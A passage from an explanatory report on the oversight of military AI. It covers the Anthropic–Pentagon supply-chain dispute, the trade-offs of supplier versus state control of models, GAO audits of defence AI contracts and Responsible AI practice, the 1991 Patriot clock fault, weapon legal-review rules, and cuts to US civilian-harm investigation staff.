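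Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. The label under the 2018 law therefore remained in force going into December. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

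### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors and that none of them had raised such concerns. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) also describes Anthropic as the exception among model makers in refusing the "all lawful use" standard.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. A competitor's opinion is poor evidence of what the layer does. The layer's effect would depend largely on who hosts the model. If OpenAI runs the model on its own servers, a filter there could block a request even if the customer wanted it answered. On an isolated network, the department would run the filter itself and could remove it, unless the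 contract forbade that.

Under "all lawful uses" terms, the department's lawyers decide whether a use is allowed, whereas Anthropic's terms ruled out two uses even where the law might permit them.

### The case for state control

Governments answer for what their armed forces do, and their commanders know what they would lose by stopping a system. When commanders restricted the Patriot batteries in 2003, they weighed dangers that a distant software company would have known little about. An enemy who broke into the supplier's systems could also use a remote switch to disable every copy of the model at once. The D.C. Circuit's majority also argued that the Constitution leaves the balancing of such risks to the president and the defence secretary.

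Sole control of the off switch is of little use to armed forces that can't manage without the model. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that suppliers gain influence through ordinary business, without ill intent. A supplier can write limits into its terms, change the model's version, threaten to withdraw, or be the only party able to explain why a model refused a request. Staff also get used to one product and adapt their work to what it will do.

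Wei and Shu propose making every model replaceable. State-owned software would sit between the models and their users, put each model's output into a common format, apply the state's own limits, keep the logs and allow a return to an earlier version. People would still have to approve any consequential action. Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

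The proposal is conceptual, and Wei and Shu keep some of the underlying methods secret, so outsiders can't judge how well it would work. Even with a common format, a replacement model will make different mistakes, so the first model's clean record is no evidence of how the replacement will perform. To have a second model ready, the armed forces would need to test and monitor both.

### The case for a role for suppliers

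Suppliers know how they trained a model, and if they also host it, they can see far more of its use than any one customer can. If one request in 10,000 triggers a serious fault, a unit that sends 300 requests a week has about a 3% chance of meeting the fault in a given week. A supplier that handles ten million requests a week would have about 1,000 examples in its logs, although it might not recognise them as errors without ground truth.

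An isolated network removes this advantage, but the department could recover part of it without giving anyone the ability to switch the model off. It could show failed cases to engineers with security clearance, or send the supplier a description of them with the secrets removed. In return, the supplier could warn the department about faults that other customers had found.

There is also a good argument for letting suppliers refuse some uses. Amodei told the department that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A company that says in advance that its model isn't reliable enough to choose targets alone gives commanders time to plan without it, which cutting off the model during a battle would not. The government can also buy from another supplier if one is willing to sell.

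If every leading supplier refused the same use, however, a few companies would be setting a limit on national defence that voters hadn't approved. A written refusal may also achieve little. Anthropic couldn't see what the department did with Claude, so its two limits depended entirely on the department's compliance.

A state can control its running copy of a model and still get most of what a supplier can usefully offer, including fault reports and limits agreed beforehand. New versions create a harder conflict, because the armed forces want the improvements and only the supplier can make them. A buyer can partly protect itself by negotiating access to logs, time to test each version and the right to keep using an old one.

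### What buyers put in their contracts

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examines 13 purchases at the Department of Defense and three civilian agencies. The auditors analysed 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials responsible. They did not choose a representative sample, so the results can't show how common each problem is.

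Four of the purchases are for defence: Maven's vision models; the Air Force chatbot NIPRGPT; the Army's Project Linchpin, which provides shared AI infrastructure; and Cyclops, targeting software for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle. The table separates the defence findings from the civilian ones. FEMA is the federal disaster agency, and GSA buys goods and services for the whole government.

| Subject | Defence findings | Civilian findings |
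|---|---|---|
| Data rights | Maven officials struggled to decide which rights to buy, and still wanted training after a two-day summit on the subject | FEMA could not share a damage-assessment model's outputs with state and federal partners, because it had not obtained the rights |
| Testing terms | Maven's early contracts lacked the requirements needed to hold vendors to account | FEMA bought a planning tool through an existing contract and could not require tests after the award |
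| Continuing evaluation | Project Linchpin includes a contract for test and evaluation services | GSA runs a set of tests on leading models over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their price |
| Price | The Army rejected a licence for the XM-30 at about $300,000 per vehicle per year | GSA chose to pay for its chatbot platform by usage |

The Pentagon first funded the Maven programme without well-defined requirements, to get the technology quickly. Officials then found they could not hold vendors accountable for their weekly deliveries. They are now adding metrics and model performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. If such a contract required 90% precision on the agency's own test data, for example, the agency would have grounds to reject an update that scored 80%. That requirement would bind only the vendor, so a unit already using a bad version would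 still need an order from its own side to stop.

Data rights affect how easily a buyer can replace a model. Suppose analysts have spent two years correcting a vision model's labels. If the government owns those corrections, it can give them to a competitor to train a replacement, but if the vendor owns them, the competitor has to start without them. GAO reports that officials on some of the more established programmes thought the government should prioritise owning data over acquiring algorithms.

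Price can also give a supplier power over a system. The rejected XM-30 proposal would have cost more than $500 million a year for an implied fleet of nearly 1,700 vehicles. An army that signed such a deal would have to pay that much every year or risk losing its targeting software, even if the supplier had no technical means of switching it off.

To help its buyers, the department published a guide in August 2025 to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) points out that within five months the department was in dispute with Anthropic. A separate toolkit, meant to include standard clauses on testing, performance monitoring and data rights, was still unfinished in September 2025. None of the four agencies required its officials to record what they had learned from buying AI. For example, FEMA staff noticed that their damage-assessment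 model did not reliably distinguish types of dwelling and told the vendor, but left no record for colleagues using the same contract. The Department of Defense agreed to GAO's recommendation that it collect such lessons, including contract clauses that had worked well, and share them with other agencies.

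## What happens after a failure is noticed?

A fault report protects other units only if they receive it in time, with instructions on what to do. In 1991 the US Army received data on a timing error in its Patriot missile system two weeks before the error left a barracks undefended and 28 soldiers died. Most rules require a new legal review when someone changes a weapon, but not when someone discovers a fault that the weapon has always had. Investigations of civilian harm can uncover such faults, but in 2025 the Pentagon cut its civilian protection centre from 40 staff to nine.

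### Where a fault report can stall

Suppose an autonomous drone attacks a tractor because its software labelled the tractor a missile launcher. Several groups need to know, and each can do something that the others can't.

| Who needs the report | What they can do | How the report can stall |
|---|---|---|
| The unit | Record the time, place, software version and image | The error looks like a one-off, or nobody checks what the drone hit |
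| The programme office | Reproduce the fault, warn users and order a correction | Engineers assume that the unit used the drone in an unusual way, or they can't get the data |
| The testers | Check the correction and add the case to later tests | The test team has moved on to other work |
| The legal reviewer | Revise the approval or attach limits to it | No rule sends the report to a lawyer, because nobody has changed the weapon |
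| Other units | Avoid the situation, stop using the drone or install the correction | The warning is vague, or the new software is still on its way |

Many reports never leave the unit. Kwik notes that isolated failures happen regularly with all kinds of military equipment, so one failure doesn't necessarily make a commander doubt a system. Suppose each platoon carries out 50 strikes a month and the software normally gets 2% of them wrong, an average of one error a month. The platoons then move to a region where a hidden fault doubles the rate. Each now averages two errors a month, but a platoon would have two or more in about one month out of four even without the fault, so its commander has little reason to suspect anything. If eight platoons pool their reports, they will average 16 errors a month instead of eight. Without the fault, they would have at least 16 in fewer than one month out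 of 100.

The order of the steps also matters, because a provisional warning can reach other units well before a correction does. Suppose the unit takes two days to send its report, the programme office takes five to write a correction, testing takes ten, legal review takes seven and delivery takes four. If each step waits for the one before, the correction reaches other units after 28 days, whereas a warning could reach them on day three. If the fault causes a wrong strike every two days, 14 will happen before the correction arrives, but only one or two before the warning.

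### Dhahran, 1991

A well-documented case of a stalled fault report involves ordinary software, not AI. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery protecting Dhahran Air Base never fired at the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time to predict where it would appear next. It then ignored everything outside a limited area around that point, called the "range gate". The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second from when the crew switched it on, and had to convert that count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and this 1970s design kept only 24 bits of each number. It therefore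 lost about a ten-millionth of a second with every tenth it counted.

For a battery that has run for 100 hours, the arithmetic is as follows:

- 100 hours is 360,000 seconds, or 3.6 million tenths.
- 3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 = 0.3433 seconds.
- At about 2,000 metres per second, 0.3433 seconds corresponds to 687 metres.

GAO's distances imply that speed. Elsewhere GAO puts a Scud's speed at about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,680 metres per second, which would make the shift about 575 metres. At either speed, the computer was searching in the wrong place. Israeli crews measured a 20% shift after eight hours, and the table's last column scales that figure in proportion to running time.

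| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The Army learned of the error only because Israel had recorded it. American commanders had portable data recorders too, but decided not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received the Israeli data. Its officials told GAO that Patriot cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%. Since the error grows in proportion to running time, a 20% shift after eight hours means a 50% shift after 20 hours. The Army could easily have calculated this limit from the data, but did not. Officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed other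 crews did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time.

The engineers quickly wrote a correction, which the Army released on 16 February. On 21 February the office sent users a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that new software was coming. The office did not specify how long was too long, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail. By the time of the attack, the Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so its crew must have last restarted it at about the time the office sent the message, or earlier. The corrected software arrived on 26 February, the day after the attack, because wartime transport had taken ten days to arrange.

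Even without the new software, the crew could have avoided the error by switching the computer off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. If the message had told crews to restart every eight hours, each battery would have been offline for at most four and a half minutes a day. The battery could then have tracked the Scud, though not necessarily intercepted it, since Patriot's success rate in that war was so uncertain.

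A fault in a machine-learning model is usually harder to deal with. Engineers could use a formula to calculate the size of Patriot's error at any hour, but they have no formula for the angle from which a clothing pattern will confuse a vision model, and restarting the drone won't help. A programme office still has to decide whether to send a rough instruction now, such as a ban on flights over one district, or wait until it understands the fault.

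### Legal reviews and changed weapons

A fault can also raise doubts about whether a weapon is lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews.

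Kwik writes that states often treat the legal review of a weapon as a single check just before they adopt it, and that few disclose how they carry it out. Others, including Britain, review a weapon at several stages of its development. Many lawyers think a reviewer need only consider the normal use expected at the time of the review. On that interpretation, a rare fault that nobody foresaw doesn't make the original approval wrong. The reviewer can approve a weapon with conditions, which then become part of the rules of engagement or operating procedures. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty to review weapons covers decision-support software, because such software may not count as a "means or method of warfare".

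Article 36 contains no test for when a changed weapon counts as new, so states have written their own. Australia reviews adaptations and modifications of existing weapons. Britain conducts another review if a system's use or capability changes. These tests work well for a missile with a bigger warhead but are harder to apply to a model that keeps learning in the field, because it changes in very small steps and no single step may seem to need a legal review. Kwik thinks people often overstate this worry, since altering a few of a model's internal numbers does not fundamentally change its behaviour.

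### The re-review clause in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 sets a more detailed test, although the pending revision could change it. Under the 2023 text, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

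A modified version of an approved weapon needs both approvals again if it differs substantially in any of these respects:

- its algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments in which the department intends to use it
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures that the department expects from an enemy

The difference must also take the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval. The directive does not define "substantially", so whether an update needs new approvals depends largely on how broadly the officials worded the earlier one. If they approved a drone for attacking tanks in the desert, an update that lets it attack radar trucks would change its intended targets, and retraining it to recognise tanks in snow would change both its algorithm and its environment. Either could require new approvals. If they had approved the drone for attacking all military vehicles in any open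 country, that approval might cover both updates.

The clause applies to modified versions and "variants", so it is unclear whether it covers an identical drone that a commander sends to a new country. The commander would still have to use the drone in a way consistent with its testing and approval. A working group of officials can advise on whether a weapon needs another review, but only if someone asks. The service that owns the weapon submits it for approval, so the organisation that wants to keep using the weapon will often be the first to judge whether it needs another review.

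The clause doesn't apply to weapons exempt from senior review, such as semi-autonomous ones, unless a modification ends the exemption. A Patriot battery defending an air base would probably be exempt too, even though the Patriot's automatic mode contributed to the 2003 shootdowns. The services must still arrange a legal review of any modification to an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The deputy secretary can waive the repeat senior review for urgent military need, but that waiver doesn't cover the legal review.

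The directive can be stricter about a repair than about the fault. If engineers retrain a drone to stop it from mistaking civilians for fighters, a large enough change to its algorithm would require two new approvals, while the faulty drone keeps the approval it already has. This gives a programme a reason to make small repairs or to delay a thorough one.

### New knowledge of an old fault

Kwik mainly criticizes clauses like this for covering changes in a system or its setting but not changes in what people know about the system. Kwik calls a change in knowledge "epistemic transformation" and illustrates it with the two hypothetical cases described earlier, the drones that a clothing pattern confuses and the language model that responds to urgent questions. Both systems stay in use for a month, and both had their faults from the start, so only what people know about them has changed since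 their reviews.

The table applies four rules to the drone case. The Australian, British and Belgian wording is as Kwik gives it.

| Rule | What leads to a new review | Would the discovery of the fault be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2018 | Adaptation or modification of an existing weapon | No |
| Britain, 2016 | Any change in a system's use or capability | No |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | A substantial difference in one of five respects, outside the earlier approval | No |
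| Belgium, 2018 | New relevant information after the legal review | Yes, on a literal reading |

Belgium's rule is an important exception. It requires the country's armed forces to resubmit a weapon if relevant information becomes available after the reviewers have finished. Kwik mentions the rule as an example of reviews that respond to information arising during development, but the clause Kwik quotes is not limited to development. Reports of the same error from several platoons would surely qualify. This suggests that other states could close the gap by adding one sentence to their rules, although that would achieve little if nobody sent those reports to the reviewers.

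A software fault is present in every copy and can recur whenever the same conditions occur. This weakens one possible defence of the usual clauses, that every weapon sometimes fails. Kwik acknowledges that a state wouldn't normally reconsider the legality of a rocket because one froze in freakish weather. But someone who knows about a software fault after the first few deaths can prevent more, and Kwik's proposals are based on that possibility.

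### Kwik's two mechanisms

Kwik proposes one mechanism for the lawyers who review weapons and another for the commanders who use them. The mechanism for lawyers, Iterative Review, would make every legal approval provisional. Reviewers would keep collecting data after a weapon enters service, without waiting for complaints, and would revise their conclusions as they learned more. Any new restriction would take effect at once. Kwik compares Iterative Review to methods already common in commercial software and in the certification of medicines.

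The drone's fault is so rare that the reviewers probably wouldn't find the drone unlawful, but they might ban it from regions where people commonly wear distinctive patterned clothing. Kwik thinks reviewers could reasonably revoke the language model's approval, since a model that detects urgency might also respond to anger or desperation in ways that nobody has tested.

The commanders' version is Iterative Assessment in Deployment. It starts with finding out what happened after each attack, including to civilians. Platoons would send reports to their superiors and the legal reviewers, and share them with each other so that commanders could notice a pattern. Commanders would then have to act on what they learned, even if their own drones had never made the mistake, because those drones run the same software.

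Kwik compares how four platoon commanders might respond to reports that the drones are killing local civilians. Commander A stops using the drones. Commander B orders more surveillance and flies them only where there are no local civilians. Commander C uses them only for defence, such as against counterattacks in areas without local civilians. Kwik considers these three responses reasonable. Commander D guesses that the civilians' traditional dress is the cause and allows flights whenever nobody nearby is wearing it.

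D's guess happens to be right, but Kwik calls the decision unreasonable because D has no evidence for it. The reports show only that the victims were local civilians. Until someone finds the cause, commanders should plan for the broadest plausible explanation. For the language model, that means suspending it, because the officers can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

This caution deprives Commander A's platoon of whatever protection the drone gave it, and it may be unnecessary, because a few unrelated accidents can look like a pattern. The right response therefore depends on how much a unit needs the system, as Kwik accepts in a footnote about systems critical to an operation.

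### Cost, delay and the law

Kwik concedes that armies rarely adopt such measures, because they take a lot of time, labour and equipment. While a drone studies the damage from one strike, it isn't looking for the next threat. If assessing civilian harm took two hours of an analyst's time per strike, a day with 1,000 strikes would occupy 250 analysts on eight-hour shifts. A random sample of one strike in ten would need only 25. It would miss many individual errors, but it could still reveal a common fault.

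Some parts of the proposal take much less work. A platoon can send its neighbours a short message about a misidentification, and a drone can record its inputs and outputs automatically. Kwik suggests requiring manufacturers to build in this kind of recording and points out that the US Navy's Aegis system already has something like an aircraft's black box.

Delay is a more serious problem for legal reviews than for commanders. Each of the imagined cases lasted a month, and Kwik expects Iterative Review to take longer than that, so civilians would remain at risk in the meantime. At Dhahran, two weeks was long enough to write a correction but not to deliver it. A formal review can prevent the same failure in the next operation, but people already using the weapon have to act sooner.

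Kwik also accepts that Iterative Review is a proposal for what the law should be, since existing law does not clearly require it. Article 36 lists no stage after adoption, and unwritten customary law probably requires even less. Kwik's case for the duties of commanders is stronger, because the law of war already requires commanders to take feasible precautions against foreseeable harm to civilians. The Pentagon's law of war manual lists post-attack assessments among these precautions.

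But the law also gives commanders a reason not to look for faults. A commander who keeps using a drone after learning that it mistakes civilians for fighters may be breaking the law, while one who never found out may have done nothing unlawful. Kwik avoids this problem by assuming that everyone acts in good faith. Less scrupulous armies could protect themselves by collecting less information, so requiring investigations would probably work better than relying on voluntary good practice.

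### Is there a register of military AI incidents?

None of the national rules or alliance principles compared earlier sets up a register of military AI incidents, though an army could keep a classified one. The US Senate committee's draft defence act proposes an incident repository but is not law, and the EU's reporting duties don't cover purely military AI.

A register would need a broad definition of an incident. A register limited to mistakes by AI models might exclude the Minab school strike, where the reported error was an old database entry. It would include that strike if units had to report every suspected wrong strike in which AI played any part. Investigators could determine the cause later, since units usually don't know it when they report.

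The register would also need to record how often units use each system, so that readers can compare incident rates. If one system had ten incidents in 10,000 uses and another had three in 300, the second would have fewer incidents but a higher rate, at 1% compared with 0.1%.

### What investigations of civilian harm can supply

Investigators of civilian harm start with the people who were hurt. They can interview witnesses, establish who died and find out what a building was used for, none of which a drone's log can show. In the case of the language model, the officers did not know anything was wrong until a non-governmental organisation published a report. Military damage assessments would probably not have revealed the problem. Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan, who found that American assessments were often slow and incomplete and rarely considered the effect on civilians.

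These investigations also have gaps. They don't reveal the targets a system missed or the munitions a drone wasted on wrecked tanks. They may show that a strike killed a family but not whether the choice of house came from the software, an analyst or an old intelligence file. Investigators need the strike's log to find that out.

Even with logs, investigators can't judge the software by its failures alone. They also need to know how many successful strikes began with its recommendations. Suppose they confirm 20 wrong strikes and find that 15 began with a recommendation from the software. If 90% of all strikes began that way, and the software was exactly as reliable as the analysts, about 18 of the 20 wrong strikes would be expected to have begun with the software. Finding 15 therefore wouldn't show that the software was less reliable than the analysts.

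### The American civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon launched its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in 2022, after years of heavy civilian casualties in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere. It placed specialists in regional commands to help commanders understand civilian life in combat zones, and in 2023 it opened the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The programme collected the kind of ground truth needed to check Maven, though it did not specialise in AI.

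*Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth asked the top commanders early in 2025 whether to cut the programme. He offered them three options: cutting 65% of the staff but keeping the programme running, leaving only a small office in Washington, or abolishing the programme. Nine commanders chose the 65% cut, and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command, which would choose the targets in the war with Iran a year later, wanted to keep all 16 of its specialists. It warned in a memo that cuts would increase the "risk of target misidentification".

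Hegseth went ahead with deep cuts. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. Two defence officials told Turse in July 2026 that the number had not changed and that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike. The centre also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The assistant might help the remaining staff get through more paperwork, but it can't make up for missing evidence.

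In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, published an evaluation of how well the department had carried out the plan. It found progress until 2025, after which officials in effect began shutting down parts of the plan, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Hegseth never announced a decision on the proposed changes, but the funding ended anyway. The Intercept (2026) reports that on the day of the watchdog's report, the top commander of the Iran war said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The report noted that the military had stopped funding a database it could have used to do so.

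The cuts may also be illegal. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal legislation in this area. But Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* quotes Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, telling the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now". The Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, concluded in an analysis for Just Security that the Pentagon was breaking federal law and its own policy.

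The Pentagon still publishes a yearly count of civilian casualties. For 2025, it acknowledged killing 153 civilians and injuring 243. Zahn (2026) argues in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that the count leaves dozens of victims unaccounted for. It also excludes deaths from airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (CBS News, 2026). These totals can't reveal a fault in a targeting system unless someone links each case to the software and data used in the strike.

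Rose and Allam also report that by August 2026 the department was considering restoring part of the programme. The following month, an international group that the United States helped found met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in war. No American delegation attended, according to Allam and Rose (2026), in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

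## Do defence organisations follow their own rules?

The best public evidence comes from the United States, and it is mixed. In 2025 auditors asked officials about ten military AI projects. Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after fielding, and three did not know whether there would be any. The division that promotes responsible AI use across the Pentagon had filled only three of its ten posts. Leaders who want to field AI faster argue that moving too slowly is the greater danger. They may be right, but only if someone checks how the fielded systems perform, and the Pentagon has cut or understaffed several offices that would help do this.

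### What the auditors measured

GAO's October 2026 report, the source of the count of 378 AI uses, is mainly an audit of Responsible AI, the department's approach to applying its 2020 principles. The auditors compared projects with six tenets from a May 2021 memo from the deputy secretary of defence. Among other things, the tenets call for department-wide oversight, verification and "real-time monitoring", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

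Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are "not a department instruction", though the department has signalled that staff should implement them, so a project that ignores one may not break a binding rule. Directive 3000.09 is binding, and it requires the service that owns an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to provide for monitoring. The ten projects included software that recognises targets automatically. If that software was part of a weapon, its owner had a duty to monitor it even if the memo is not binding.

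### Ten projects

GAO auditors asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each, in a survey that ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, Defense Intelligence Agency, Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the commands for special operations and cyber operations. Central Command, which used Maven to help pick targets in Iran, was not among them.

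| Subject | Answers about the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after fielding | 7 expected it; 3 did not know |
| Risks in operational use | 6 offices had identified some; 4 had not |
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | 4 said their project had none |
| Oversight bodies in the organisation's guidance | 9 had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in the organisation's guidance | 7 had taken steps to set them up |

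The seven positive answers about monitoring are weaker evidence than they look, because they describe what officials expected to happen and "monitoring" can mean many things. A team that is alerted whenever a server fails could honestly say that it monitors its system continuously, yet never learn that a third of the system's labels are wrong. A stricter survey would have asked who collects ground truth, how many outcomes they check each month and what error rate would make them act.

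It is unclear whether the four offices that had identified no operational risks had looked for any. A finding of no risk would be hard to believe for software that recognises targets, because snow or a new kind of camouflage can make it much less accurate.

Some of the projects were in their early stages, Czyz told NPR, which makes a "don't know" answer less alarming. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to verify a monitoring regime before fielding, not at the start of development. But engineers have to make some design decisions early. If investigators will later need the image that a drone's software processed, the drone needs storage for it, and adding storage to a finished design is slow and expensive.

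The auditors also heard about practical obstacles. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps answered that people working on classified systems had no access to Responsible AI tools there. This gap is serious because much targeting work takes place on classified networks. An Air Force response said that companies' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Without that information, a unit can still measure a model's error rate, but it will have more trouble working out why errors occur or where to expect more.

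### How far ten answers go

GAO calls the survey "nongeneralizable", meaning that it can't be used to estimate how common any answer is across the department. The ten projects are less than 3% of the 378 reported uses, and officials told the auditors that the true total was probably higher. The sample wasn't random, so no margin of error can be calculated from it, and even a random sample with a result of seven out of ten would be compatible with about 35% to 93% of all projects. An organisation that offered its best-run project would make the results too favourable, while one that offered a project years from fielding would make them too unfavourable.

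A small sample can still disprove a claim about every project. If the department said that the officials on every AI project knew how their project would be monitored, three "don't know" answers would disprove that.

The results are also old. The survey closed five months before the January 2026 strategy required the department to speed up, and six months before the war with Iran. The auditors updated their project summaries with information up to March 2026, but the audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026. At the pace the new strategy sets, the department could replace a language model many times in that period. An audit this long can establish whether an organisation has a way to monitor its systems, but commanders can't rely on it to find faults in time.

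### A council without a charter

The services and agencies are supposed to use the Responsible AI Working Council to compare their methods and solve shared problems. The council has existed since May 2021 but did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on managing AI risks.

Officials from four organisations told the auditors that collaboration would have helped with difficulties they had during the gap. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officer, had trouble coordinating its share of the department's plan. The Air Force was building its own oversight system and struggled to find out what others were doing. Nobody linked these difficulties to a failure in the field. But a service that can't easily learn how another one checks its models will have to invent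 its own method, and their results may not be comparable.

The council has resumed its meetings, but it still has no charter setting out its responsibilities or how often it meets. The auditors therefore warned that it "is at risk of lapsing again".

### Three people for 378 uses

GAO writes that the Responsible AI Division, part of the department's AI office, has the job of building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, while also reducing policy barriers. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for this work, including an AI ethicist, but by February 2026 the division had filled three. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring.

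If three people divided the 378 uses, each would have 126, or about two working days a year for each use. Ten people would have between six and seven days for each. These figures exaggerate the burden, because the services and agencies are supposed to apply the principles themselves and the division only guides them. But officials in the survey said that better access to people who know the guidelines would help them, and the division lacks such people.

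The shortage is part of a wider one. *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the department shed about 10% of its civilian workforce in 2025 without consistently analysing the effect on readiness. The department also hasn't finished identifying its AI workforce. In December 2023, GAO recommended that it set a timeline for defining and identifying these staff. The department partly agreed. In August 2024 it planned to label the relevant jobs in its personnel records by September 2026, but said it needed more money. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. Until it has those records, the department can't easily tell whether it has enough people to monitor its systems, or where they work.

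### What a count of finished tasks leaves out

In April 2026, nearly four years into the 2022 plan, the AI office's own records listed 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort as unfinished. The other 35 (55%) were apparently complete.

That percentage gives every task the same weight. One of the first tasks the department completed was to appoint or hire people to lead the work in each of its parts. This was a sensible first step, but an organisation can do it quickly. Building a reliable way to collect ground truth from a battlefield might take years, and it would count as one task too. The percentage also doesn't measure results, so the department could finish all 64 tasks while the error rates of its fielded systems rose.

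To find out whether Responsible AI works, the department would need measures that could show it failing. For example, it could publish the share of fielded systems that have a recent error rate calculated from checked outcomes, or the average time between the first report of a fault and a warning to other units.

### The department's response

GAO recommended that the AI office define the council's responsibilities and meeting schedule, and that it deal with the division's need for staff. The department accepted both recommendations by email. It had carried out neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication, too soon to fault it for the delay. It did not answer when NPR asked when it would carry them out.

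The auditors' earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing were still open in May 2026, and the new report suggests that Congress consider ordering the department to carry them out.

### An earlier audit, and what has changed

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) found that the office's charter was still a draft in June 2024. The deputy secretary had told the office and the department's administrators to issue it by 1 June 2022. Officials blamed the delay on the amount of coordination required across the department and a shortage of staff to publish policies. People in the AI office and in the office of the department's chief information officer said the lack of policy had caused confusion about the AI office's role.

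The evaluation was originally meant to also cover how the office bought and developed AI. The Inspector General dropped that part after finding that the basic policies were missing, and said a later evaluation might cover it. The evaluation therefore did not test any AI products.

Some of this has changed. The office produced its overdue plan for carrying out the department's 2023 AI strategy before the evaluation was published, so the Inspector General closed that recommendation. GAO cites the charter as the basis of the office's authority over AI policy, so the charter now exists too. What the office had finished, and when, is not always clear. GAO says the office shared implementation guidance for the strategy in March 2024, but the DoD Inspector General found the implementation plan still in draft that June. These may be two documents, or the office may have circulated a single document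 before approving it.

The office was also renamed the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). In September, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The new name does not alter any existing regulation, and the department says current programmes will continue without interruption.

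A change to the office's website may matter more. The site used to describe the office's structure and senior staff but now names only its head and principal deputy, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System. An anonymous source said the officer appointed in August to run it had left the post and several other senior jobs were vacant.

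Someone may well be in charge of Maven without the Pentagon saying so, and soldiers who use the platform can presumably find out whom to call, but outsiders can't. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, told Vincent that who runs such a programme "isn't a minor detail". If a member of Congress wants to ask why Maven recommended a school as a target, it helps to know who is responsible for the platform.

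### Fewer independent testers

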